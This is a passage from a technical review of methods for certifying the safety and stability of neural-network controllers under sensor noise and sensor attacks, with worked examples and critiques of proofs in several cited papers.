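In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) add independent noise e to the controller's measurement of every state coordinate, so the closed loop is x⁺ = f(x, π(x + e)). They also report that Žikelić and colleagues had already extended the earlier method to learn controllers that reach a goal and avoid an unsafe set with a required probability.

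The quantity they bound is the total reward that a controller from reinforcement learning collects before it reaches a terminal state. Write r for the reward of a step. An upper certificate is a function H that satisfies

r + E[H(x⁺)] ≤ H(x) at every non-terminal state

and lies between two numbers K and K′ at the terminal states. The reward collected so far plus H never rises on average, so the expected total is at most H(x₀) − K. A lower certificate reverses the inequality, and the expected total is then at least H(x₀) − K′. If every step earns a reward of 1, the total is the number of steps, and the upper condition becomes the condition for reaching a goal with d = 1.

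H is a network, and the checker uses the same grid and noise cells. Some controllers divide the state space into regions and apply one fixed action in each. For those, the program calculates the exact probability that a noisy reading falls in each region, which cut the total time by up to 35%. The times in the table are for the other controllers and include training H.

| Task | State variables | Noise on each coordinate | Upper certificate | Lower certificate |
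|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 2,076 s | 2,302 s |
| CartPole | 4 | uniform, up to 0.2 | 1,427 s | 1,658 s |
| B1 | 2 | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.3 | 623 s | 1,036 s |
| B1 | 2 | uniform, up to 0.5 | 647 s | 1,225 s |

CartPole is the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and B1 is a standard test system with a continuous input. Zhi and colleagues also tested MountainCar, a car that must build up speed to climb a hill, and another standard system, B2. For comparison, they simulated 200 runs from each starting state. In their plots, the average simulated reward lies between the certified bounds, and the gaps are small. More noise lowered the reward on MountainCar but didn't clearly widen the gap between the bounds.

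The bounds are close to the simulations partly because a term in the training loss pulls H towards the best or worst simulated reward, with an allowance of 0.1. This doesn't make a checked bound wrong, but it means the simulations are not an independent test of how tight the bounds are.

A more serious problem is that the grid argument needs a Lipschitz constant for the controller. The CartPole and MountainCar controllers choose from a list of discrete actions, so they are discontinuous and have no such constant. Noise could be used to repair the argument, at least for one reading with uniform noise up to ε. Moving the state by τ then changes the probability of any action by at most τ/(2ε), so the average over the noise changes gradually even though the action jumps. The published margin doesn't use this fact.

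The paper also bounds the probability that a run's total reward falls far outside the expected range. The proof seems to contain a gap, since it replaces the process at the end of the run with the process after one step. For example, if each toss of a fair coin adds or subtracts 1, the sum after 100 tosses is at least 10 about 18% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, gives a valid bound of 61% when applied to all 100 steps, but essentially zero when applied to one. The simulated frequencies lie within the published bounds, but this doesn't fix the proof.

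### Noise that fades at the target

Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, study continuous-time systems in which random noise acts on the state at every instant. They train a network V to satisfy a stochastic version of Zubov's equation, whose solution separates the states that have some chance of converging from those that have none. The solver dReal then checks that V decreases on average. If it decreases everywhere in the set where V < c, except at the target, then a state starting at x₀ in that set has a probability of at least 1 − V(x₀)/c of staying in the set and converging to the target. For example, if V(x₀) is a tenth of c, the probability is at least 90%.

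The state can converge to the target itself only because Su and colleagues assume that the noise vanishes there, which rules out a sensor with constant noise. For constant noise, one can require V to fall on average only where its value lies between a lower level c₁ and the upper level c. The same argument then shows that the state reaches c₁ before c with the same probability, but it does not show how long the state stays near the target afterwards.

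### Sensors that may be false

No probability distribution can credibly describe the readings of a hijacked sensor, but other sensors may still be reliable. In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) assume that the designer has a list of *attack patterns*, each a set of sensors that an attacker might control together. At most one pattern occurs, and nobody knows which. The sensors in that pattern can report any values, while the remaining sensors and the plant have random noise.

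For every pattern of compromised sensors, the program runs an extended Kalman filter, an observer that gives less weight to noisier sensors. Each filter ignores the sensors in its pattern, so the filter for the real pattern uses only uncompromised readings. Because the real pattern is unknown, the program looks for an input that satisfies the barrier condition at all the estimates, each with a margin for estimation error.

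Two distance sensors are enough for the vehicle at the wall. Each sensor has its own filter to estimate the distance, and the safety filter has to keep the vehicle safe under both estimates, so in effect it uses the lower one. If one sensor is uncompromised, the vehicle can't hit the wall, although a false low reading from the other can stop it too early.

In a corridor, the constraints can contradict each other. Suppose the vehicle is at 0.5 m, in the middle of a corridor 1 metre wide, and has three position sensors, any one of which may be compromised. Sensor 1 reads 3.5 m and the others correctly read 0.5 m. For simplicity, each filter ignores one sensor and averages the other two. The estimate is then 0.5 m when the filter ignores sensor 1, and 2 m when it ignores sensor 2 or sensor 3. Without margins, an estimate x̂ requires an input between −x̂ and 1 − x̂, so no input satisfies all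 three constraints.

To resolve such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues run another filter for each pair of patterns, ignoring the sensors in both. When two estimates disagree by more than a threshold, the program compares each with the estimate from the pair's filter and discards any that differs from it by more than half the threshold. In the corridor, the filter that ignores sensors 1 and 2 relies on sensor 3 and gives 0.5 m, so the program discards the estimate that ignores only sensor 2. The filter that ignores sensors 1 and 3 relies on sensor 2 and rules out the estimate that ignores only sensor 3, which leaves the correct estimate. If there is still no acceptable input, the program discards the estimates that fit their own sensors worst.

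This requires considerable redundancy, because the sensors left after removing any two patterns must still determine the state well enough. It also requires 55 filters for ten patterns, and 1,035 filters for the 45 patterns that arise if any 2 of 10 sensors may be false.

### Training the fault-tolerant barrier

The barrier network h has to leave room for an input that works for all the patterns at once. The training loss has three parts:

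- safe states that h marks as unsafe, which keeps the certified set large,
- unsafe states that h marks as safe,
- states near the boundary of the certified set where the barrier condition fails for some pattern.

For the last part, a quadratic program looks for the smallest input that satisfies the conditions for all the patterns at each sampled state.

The theorem states that the plant stays safe for all time with probability at least 1 − η under any listed pattern, where η is the failure probability the designer chooses. It assumes that the loss for the last two parts is zero and that the sample spacing tends to zero. In any real training run the spacing is nonzero, and the method lacks the Lipschitz margin that Lechner and colleagues use to cover the gaps between samples.

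The claim that the guarantee holds "for all time" is also too strong. The theorem relies on the Kalman filter's error staying below a fixed radius forever, but noise that never stops will eventually push the error past any radius. The barrier condition also limits only the average motion. Suppose random gusts act on the vehicle at the wall, its readings are exact, and the safety filter applies the smallest permitted input, u = −x. The vehicle's position then fluctuates around the wall, and in the long run it spends half the time on the wrong side. The margins in the paper's condition make crossings much rarer, but a sound guarantee would bound the probability of a crossing within a finite time, as a supermartingale certificate can.

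In the robot test, the state is two position coordinates and a direction, and the robot must stay at least 0.2 units from a pedestrian. Two satellite receivers and a motion sensor supply five readings, and each of the two patterns falsifies one position reading. Training on 32,768 samples took about ten minutes. In the CARLA simulator, the robot hit the pedestrian when it used a neural barrier trained without regard to attacks, but stayed clear when it used the fault-tolerant one.

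The second test used a spacecraft with six state variables that must stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from its target. The attack added a random offset with mean −1 to one position reading. The ordinary barrier failed again, and the fault-tolerant one succeeded. Training used only 4,096 samples, one per cell of side length 1. On average, about four of these would fall inside the forbidden sphere around the target, so a loss of zero is weak evidence that h is correct there.

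Both tests compare single trajectories, and neither needs the conflict rule. With only two patterns, the filter that ignores both suspect sensors never uses compromised data, so a safety filter could use it alone. The method is more useful in cases like the corridor, where every sensor is suspect and ignoring them all would leave no measurements.

### Attacks outside the list

If the false sensors don't fit inside any listed pattern, every filter may use at least one false reading, and the guarantee no longer applies. The conflict rule can then make matters worse. Suppose that sensors 1 and 2 in the corridor both add 3 m, while the list allows for only one false sensor. The estimate that ignores sensor 3 is 3.5 m, and the other two are 2 m. The filters that ignore sensor 3 and one other sensor rely on either sensor 1 or sensor 2, so both give 3.5 m. The program therefore discards the two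 estimates that use sensor 3's correct reading and keeps the one based only on false readings. The vehicle then steers away from a distant wall that it estimates to be close, and hits the wall on its left.

Such attacks are likely to come through sensors that share a cause of failure. The robot test lists a false reading for each position coordinate separately. The order of the readings suggests that both suspect readings come from the same satellite receiver. If so, an attacker who spoofs its signal would probably change both at once, and the list doesn't include that case.

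A designer can add patterns only if enough sensors remain. If all the sensors measure the same quantity and any two may be false, the conflict rule needs at least five sensors, because it can require ignoring four.

### Calibrating the error bound from recorded runs

The barrier filters that rely on a deterministic bound ε do not specify how to obtain it. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, obtain ε by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one without assuming a particular error distribution.

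They simulate 500 runs in which the true state is known and record the largest estimation error in each. They take the 476th smallest of these 500 errors, 0.0742, as the bound. If a new run comes from the same process as the calibration runs, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 501 possible places in the ranking. That error is therefore at most 0.0742 with probability at least 476/501, or 95%.

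The safety filter enlarges every obstacle to allow for this error. Its barrier comes from solving a differential equation on a grid, not from training, but the calibrated bound could also serve as ε for a neural barrier. Any filter that is safe for errors up to ε would then be safe with probability at least 95% over one run.

The method treats a whole run as one observation, so errors within a run may be correlated. This is an advantage over supermartingale certificates that assume independent errors. The guarantee also covers a sensor bias if it occurs as often in calibration as in use. However, the 95% is an average over runs, so if 5% of runs start in a difficult region, the bound could fail in all of them.

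The test plant is a point mass that moves in a plane and must pass between obstacles. Its sensors measure position with a uniform error of up to 0.1 in each direction, and an observer estimates the velocity. The guarantee covers 5 seconds. Jahanshahi and Chen report that the mass stayed safe in more than 95% of runs.

The calibration checks the error only every 0.02 seconds, so the proof also needs a bound on how fast the error can change between checks. The paper uses 0.0146 per second, which is too low, because a reading error of 0.1 can change the position error at 0.2 per second under the observer's equations. A valid bound would raise the error radius from 0.074 to roughly 0.084, so the obstacles should be slightly larger. The sensor noise bound of 0.1315 is also too low, since errors of 0.1 in both directions have a combined size of 0.141.

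The calibrated bound is smaller than the largest reading error because the observer averages out random noise. A constant bias of 0.1 stays within the sensor's stated range, but it would push the estimation error past 0.0742 in about 0.7 seconds. A calibration run with independent noise is very unlikely to contain such a bias.

Extending the bound beyond 5 seconds requires a new calibration, because the observer never corrects its velocity estimate and the effects of random pushes on the plant accumulate. Even for twelve separate 5-second runs, each with a 95% guarantee, the guaranteed probability that all of them stay within the bound is only 40%.

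## Evidence from samples, simulated attacks and recorded data

Conformal prediction uses a finite number of runs to bound the estimation error. Researchers also check the certificate itself on finitely many states, but how much this proves depends on what they know about the states in between.

### Random samples

The simplest check is to test the certificate's conditions at randomly sampled states. In 2021, Dawson and colleagues relied on sampled states for a combined Lyapunov and barrier function that had to hold for a range of plant parameters. That range accounts for errors in the plant model but not for errors in measurement.

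Suppose that N samples not used in training all pass. If violations filled a share p of the region, the chance that every sample missed them would be (1 − p)ᴺ. With N = 10,000, this chance falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.03%, so one can be 95% confident that violations fill at most 0.03% of the region.

Even 0.03% of the box's volume can be a wide region in many dimensions. A cube with that share of a six-dimensional box has sides 26% as long as the box's, compared with 1.7% for a square with the same share of a two-dimensional box. A trajectory could easily enter a region the size of the six-dimensional cube and settle there.

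With measurement errors, the check must also sample the error e, and random draws rarely find harmful errors. Suppose the worst error for a six-state plant has every coordinate near its positive limit. A uniformly random error has all six coordinates in the top tenth of their ranges only once in a million draws on average. A gradient search finds harmful errors much faster, but its samples are not random, so the 95% no longer applies.

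### A grid with a Lipschitz margin

The grid check that Lechner and colleagues used for random disturbances also works without them, and it turns a finite check into a proof. Write the Lyapunov condition as c(x) ≤ 0, where

c(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x).

Suppose every state lies within τ of a grid point, and L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop g. The condition then holds everywhere if every grid point satisfies

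c(x) ≤ −L_V·(L_g + 1 − κ)·τ.

The margin is the most that c can change over a distance τ. The result is as strong as an exhaustive proof if the Lipschitz constants are true upper bounds.

The margin can't hold at the target, where c is zero. In the running example with k = 3 and a required decay rate of 0.1, c(x) is −0.1|x| and the formula requires a margin of 1.7τ, so the check passes only where |x| is at least 17τ. With τ = 0.001, it fails at all states within 0.017 of the target.

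For measurement errors, the same idea applies to the two-level condition over pairs (x, e). This condition lets V stay below an inner level ρ₀ instead of falling to zero. A grid over e needs an additional margin of Cτ, where C = L_V·L_u·L_π as before. The table assumes that each state variable runs from −1 to 1, each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1, and grid points are 0.02 apart in every direction. The times assume ten million checks per second.

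| State variables | Grid over states | Grid over states and errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 points, 0.001 s | 1 million points, 0.1 s |
| 6 | 10¹² points, 28 hours | 10¹⁸ points, about 3,200 years |

One can also leave e out of the grid and require a margin of Cε at each state. This adds no grid points, but it is equivalent to the margin bound and just as conservative. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer evaluations than a uniform grid because it splits boxes only where the bound is too loose.

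### A scenario programme

A *scenario programme* replaces a condition on infinitely many states with the same condition on finitely many samples, then minimises the worst violation η. Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025) use one in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* to train a network V for a plant they can study only by choosing a state and an input and observing the next state.

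The property they want concerns pairs of trajectories. *Incremental* input-to-state stability requires that

distance at time t ≤ β(distance at time 0, t) + γ(largest difference between the inputs),

where β and γ play the same roles as in ordinary input-to-state stability. This would be useful for sensor errors if the input were e. Comparing a run with errors to a run without them, from the same start, would bound everything the errors can do. In the running example with k = 3, the two runs never differ by more than 1.5ε.

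V is now a function of two states, x and x̂. It must lie between k₁‖x − x̂‖^a and k₂‖x − x̂‖^b for chosen constants, and it must fall at each step except for an allowance that depends on the difference between the inputs. Training minimises η over all pairs of samples. Basu and colleagues then prove that V is valid everywhere if

η + Lτ ≤ 0,

where every state and every input lies within τ of a sample, and L combines the Lipschitz constants of V, the plant and the bounds. This is the grid condition in another form. Scenario programmes often use random samples and give a guarantee in probability, but here the samples have to cover the whole space and the conclusion is deterministic. The training loss includes the validity condition and a term that limits the steepness of V, so no separate checker is needed afterwards.

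As stated, however, the validity condition can't be met. The pairs include each sample paired with itself, where the distance is zero and the two bounds on V become −V ≤ η and V ≤ η, so η can't be negative. Leaving out identical pairs isn't enough, because neighbouring samples create the same conflict. Leaving out all pairs closer than some fixed distance would repair the condition. The proof would then show that trajectories approach each other to within roughly that distance, much as leaving out a ball around the target gives convergence to a neighbourhood.

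Two further assumptions matter for sensor errors. The state must never leave the sampled region, which is part of what a safety proof has to establish. Because the plant is unknown, its Lipschitz constants must also be estimated from data, and the guarantee fails if the estimates are too low. Working with pairs also squares the number of points, so the million combinations of state and error for a two-state plant become 10¹² pairs. Basu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a system with one state variable and on a DC motor.

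### Certifying a policy under a persistent attack

Simulation follows whole trajectories instead of single steps, so it shows how errors build up over time, but each run covers only one sequence of errors. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) measures how much this matters by comparing random simulation with a certificate and an attack computed for the same controller.

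The controller is a small ReLU network trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart. At every step, with no time limit, an attacker may add a bounded error to the pole angle that the controller reads. The attack is therefore a measurement error, e, although the method also allows disturbances to the state.

The certificate is a set that the loop can't leave, and the method finds it without training a Lyapunov function. The method starts with a guess ȳ for the largest reading. Bound propagation then gives the largest plant input the network can produce from any reading up to ȳ. Since the plant model is linear, a formula gives the largest reading that such inputs and the attack can cause together. If this is at most ȳ, then by induction no reading ever exceeds ȳ. Otherwise the method increases ȳ and tries again.

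The formula applies only to stable plants, and a cart-pole is unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore split the network into a linear controller, which stabilises the plant, and a remainder, which they bound. In the running example, suppose the network's output is −3y plus a remainder of at most 0.2|y|, where y = x + e. Let ȳ be the bound on |y|. The linear part alone gives |x| ≤ 1.5ε, and the remainder adds at most 0.1ȳ. Measurement error adds at most ε to the reading, so |y| ≤ 2.5ε + 0.1ȳ. Setting ȳ equal to this bound gives ȳ = 2.78ε, so the state stays within 1.78ε of the target.

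This proves that the state stays bounded, not that it converges, and the basic version assumes the plant starts at the target. The method doesn't need the controller to be continuous. Wang and colleagues also certified a version of the controller with outputs rounded to discrete levels, for which L_π doesn't exist.

For a pole angle that must stay within 0.7 degrees, the method certified reading errors of up to about 0.074 degrees. A bound based on the network's Lipschitz constant certified 0.014 degrees. That constant was estimated from sampled slopes and may be too low, which would make the 0.014 figure too high. Both figures are for a linear approximation of the cart-pole and do not account for the approximation error.

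### An attack that random simulation missed

In a linear loop, the deviation at a given time is the sum of all past errors, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. The attacker maximizes this sum by giving every error its full size and the same sign as its coefficient. Wang and colleagues calculate these signs for the linear part of the loop and ignore the remainder, so a better attack may exist.

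They compared this with a *Monte Carlo* simulation, which draws the errors at random. With reading errors of up to 0.07 degrees:

| Errors | Length of simulation | Largest deviation of the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 million steps (5.6 hours) | 0.073° |
| Designed | 2,500 steps (50 seconds) | 0.44° |

The designed attack made the deviation six times as large by exciting the loop's resonance, much as small, well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing.

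The random simulation had a standard deviation of 1.1 in the paper's units. The designed attack reached 31.4, about 29 standard deviations, which no feasible amount of random simulation would produce. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of contributing errors, whereas the designed errors add up without cancelling. Similarly, in the running example with k = 19, the worst case is 9.5ε, but uniformly random errors give a standard deviation of 1.8ε.

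If the real sensor's errors are independent, like those in the random simulation, deviations of 0.44 degrees will practically never occur. But this result doesn't carry over to errors chosen by an attacker or caused by a vibration at the loop's natural frequency. Wang, Wu and Singh found a similar gap between random and optimised perturbations of the true state.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case deviation, and a certificate gives an upper bound. At this error level, the worst-case deviation is between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees. For errors below 0.014 degrees, the two bounds are nearly equal.

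The upper bound depends on the plant model. Wang and colleagues also learned the model from simulated runs of 30 steps each. With 100 runs, the certified limits came close to those for the known linear model. They estimated the learned model's error by refitting it to 100 resampled data sets, so a certificate based on the learned model holds with high probability at best.

### Certificates fitted to recorded trajectories

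Recorded data come from the real plant, sensors and disturbances, but cover only the trajectories that occurred. *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Shen, 2025) fits a Lyapunov function V to the altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that met severe turbulence over Greenland in 2024. V is quadratic in the tracking error (the difference between intended and actual altitude) and its rate of change. A network sets the coefficients in a form that keeps V positive.

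Training penalises every point in the record where V fails to fall. Noise makes some violations unavoidable, so Shen accepts any V that satisfies

V̇ ≤ a

and sets a to the smallest constant, zero or above, that works for the whole record. For the climb and normal cruise, a was 4.8871. For the period up to the start of the incident, it was 2.3547. For the incident itself, the network's weights diverged and training produced no certificate.

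Shen describes the condition as input-to-state stability, but it is much weaker. It lacks the term that makes V fall when the state is far from the target, so V can keep growing at rate a forever. For example, if the tracking error grows as √t, then V = (error)² has V̇ = 1. This satisfies the condition with a = 1, yet the error grows without bound.

Any finite record with finite values of V̇ also satisfies the condition for some a, whatever V is. The failure during the incident was therefore a training failure and carries little information about the aircraft. Shen acknowledges that failing to find a certificate doesn't prove instability. The values of a can't measure safety either, because doubling V doubles a.

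Noise is hard to separate from motion because the constant a combines the effects of sensor errors, turbulence and any defect in the choice of V. The method also resamples the altitude every 30 seconds before calculating rates of change, which removes most faster motion. The claim that no certificate existed within 60 seconds of the abnormal descent is therefore based on about two new samples.

*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025), a short companion paper, presents the same method for robots but reports no robot experiments. It calls the accepted violations "controlled".

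### Noise in the data and noise in the loop

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses noisy records more carefully, because it requires stability for every plant that fits them. The plant is ẋ = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix.

The Lyapunov condition includes two extra terms that together bound the effect of noise in the data, which removes the need to check each possible matrix. The terms come from the inequality 2pq ≤ αp² + q²/α, which holds for every positive α. One grows with the steepness of V and the other with the size of Z(x, u). Training adjusts α along with the networks to make the sum of the two terms as small as possible.

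For the noise-free examples, the solver dReal checked the conditions everywhere except in a small ball around the target. Inside the ball, the argument relies on a linear approximation and a second, quadratic Lyapunov function. This step needs a bound on the curvature of the closed loop, which the method takes to be the largest value found at densely sampled states. The true maximum may be higher, so this step isn't quite a proof.

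The published figures indicate roughly how far the true curvature could exceed the sampled maximum before the argument fails. The permitted radius of the ball is inversely proportional to the curvature bound. For the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model, the ball had a radius of 0.1 and the permitted radius was 0.83, so the argument would still hold if the curvature were eight times the sampled maximum. For a magnetically levitated ball, the two radii were 0.04 and 0.062, so the curvature could be only 1.5 times the sampled maximum.

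The paper describes synthesis and verification as "insulated from physical measurement noise" because only data collection involves the physical plant. Once the controller is running, though, it reads the state from sensors and applies π(x + e), where e is the measurement error, while the condition that dReal checked uses π(x).

In the running example, suppose noisy data leave the growth factor uncertain, between 1.08 and 1.12. With k = 3, the closed loop shrinks the state to between 78% and 82% of its size at each step, so the state converges to exactly zero for every growth factor in that range. Better data would narrow the range. But if the controller's measurements are off by up to ε while it runs, the state may stay 1.5ε from the target, however much data the designer collected.

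Even for the data, the noise model covers fewer kinds of error than a typical sensor produces. It allows errors only in the rates of change and treats the recorded states as exact. An engineer who calculates rates from noisy position readings has errors in both, and the state errors also enter Z(x, u).

### Monitoring a barrier while the plant runs

A finite check before deployment can miss violations, and the plant may change afterwards. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps testing a learned barrier while the plant runs. The barrier B is meant to be a supermartingale certificate. It is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, so if it is valid, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most B's starting value.

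The monitor works like a gambler who bets that B will rise. The evidence M starts at 1, and after each step the program updates it by

M ← M·(1 + λ·(next value of B − present value of B)).

The stake λ depends only on past values of B. It is larger after consistent recent rises and zero if recent changes add up to a fall. It also never exceeds 1/B, which keeps M from becoming negative. If the barrier is valid, M doesn't rise on average, so by the supermartingale argument an alarm at M = 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run, however long the run lasts. Designers can lower the threshold early in a run to get faster alarms, but this raises the bound on false alarms.

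In one test, the barrier was invalid from the start because training on samples had missed a violation. Without intervention, 42.9% of runs became unsafe. Stopping each run when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 22.7%. In another test, an added push made a valid barrier invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none of them became unsafe, so an alarm is evidence that the certificate is invalid but does not predict that the run will become unsafe.

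Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm with a controller that takes camera images and written instructions. To create faults, they either rotated the arm's movement commands, sometimes adding a dead zone that suppressed small commands, or pushed the hand with a constant force. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs when it was not stopped, and in 19 when it was stopped at the alarm. This test used the lower early threshold, which only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most about 27%, but there were no alarms in the fault-free runs.

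Some of the missed exits took only 35 to 39 steps. The cap on the stake probably contributes to such misses. When B rises in a step, M can grow by at most the same factor, so if B rises at every step, M can't exceed the factor by which B has grown overall. If such a run starts with B at 0.1, M is at most 10 when B reaches 1, and an alarm at M = 20 would come too late.

### A monitor that shares the faulty sensor

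Cao and colleagues assume that the monitor observes the true state and leave partial observation to future work. All the faults in the robot test affect the commands or the arm, not the sensors.

The false-alarm guarantee does not hold when the readings are noisy. Suppose the plant rests exactly at its target, B(x) = x², and the monitor's readings have independent random errors between −0.1 and 0.1. The simplest version of the monitor, which Cao and colleagues use for comparison, raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its first value. In 22% of runs, the first reading is so close to zero that a later reading will eventually trigger an alarm, even though the certificate is valid. The adaptive stake may reduce the problem, but its guarantee fails for the same reason.

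Missed alarms are more dangerous. If the sensor on the vehicle at the wall overstates the distance by a constant 0.3 m, it gives the same readings as a correct sensor on a vehicle 0.3 m further away. If the certificate is valid for the second vehicle, the monitor raises an alarm for it with probability at most 5%. The same limit then applies to the first vehicle, which hits the wall.

The monitor can miss a fault even when it is detectable from the readings. Take the running example with k = 3, a start at the target and a constant sensor error of −0.5. The true state moves to 0.75 and stays there, while the reading goes from −0.5 to 0.25. With an exact sensor the reading would settle at zero, so comparing each reading with the model's prediction would expose the fault. But B(y) = y² mostly falls along these readings and then levels off. With the stake rule and settings in the paper, λ stays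 at zero and M stays at 1 throughout.

The result changes if a second sensor gives the monitor the true state while the controller still uses the faulty reading. B then rises from the first step, and the monitor raises an alarm at step 11, when the state has reached 0.69 and is still inside the certified region.
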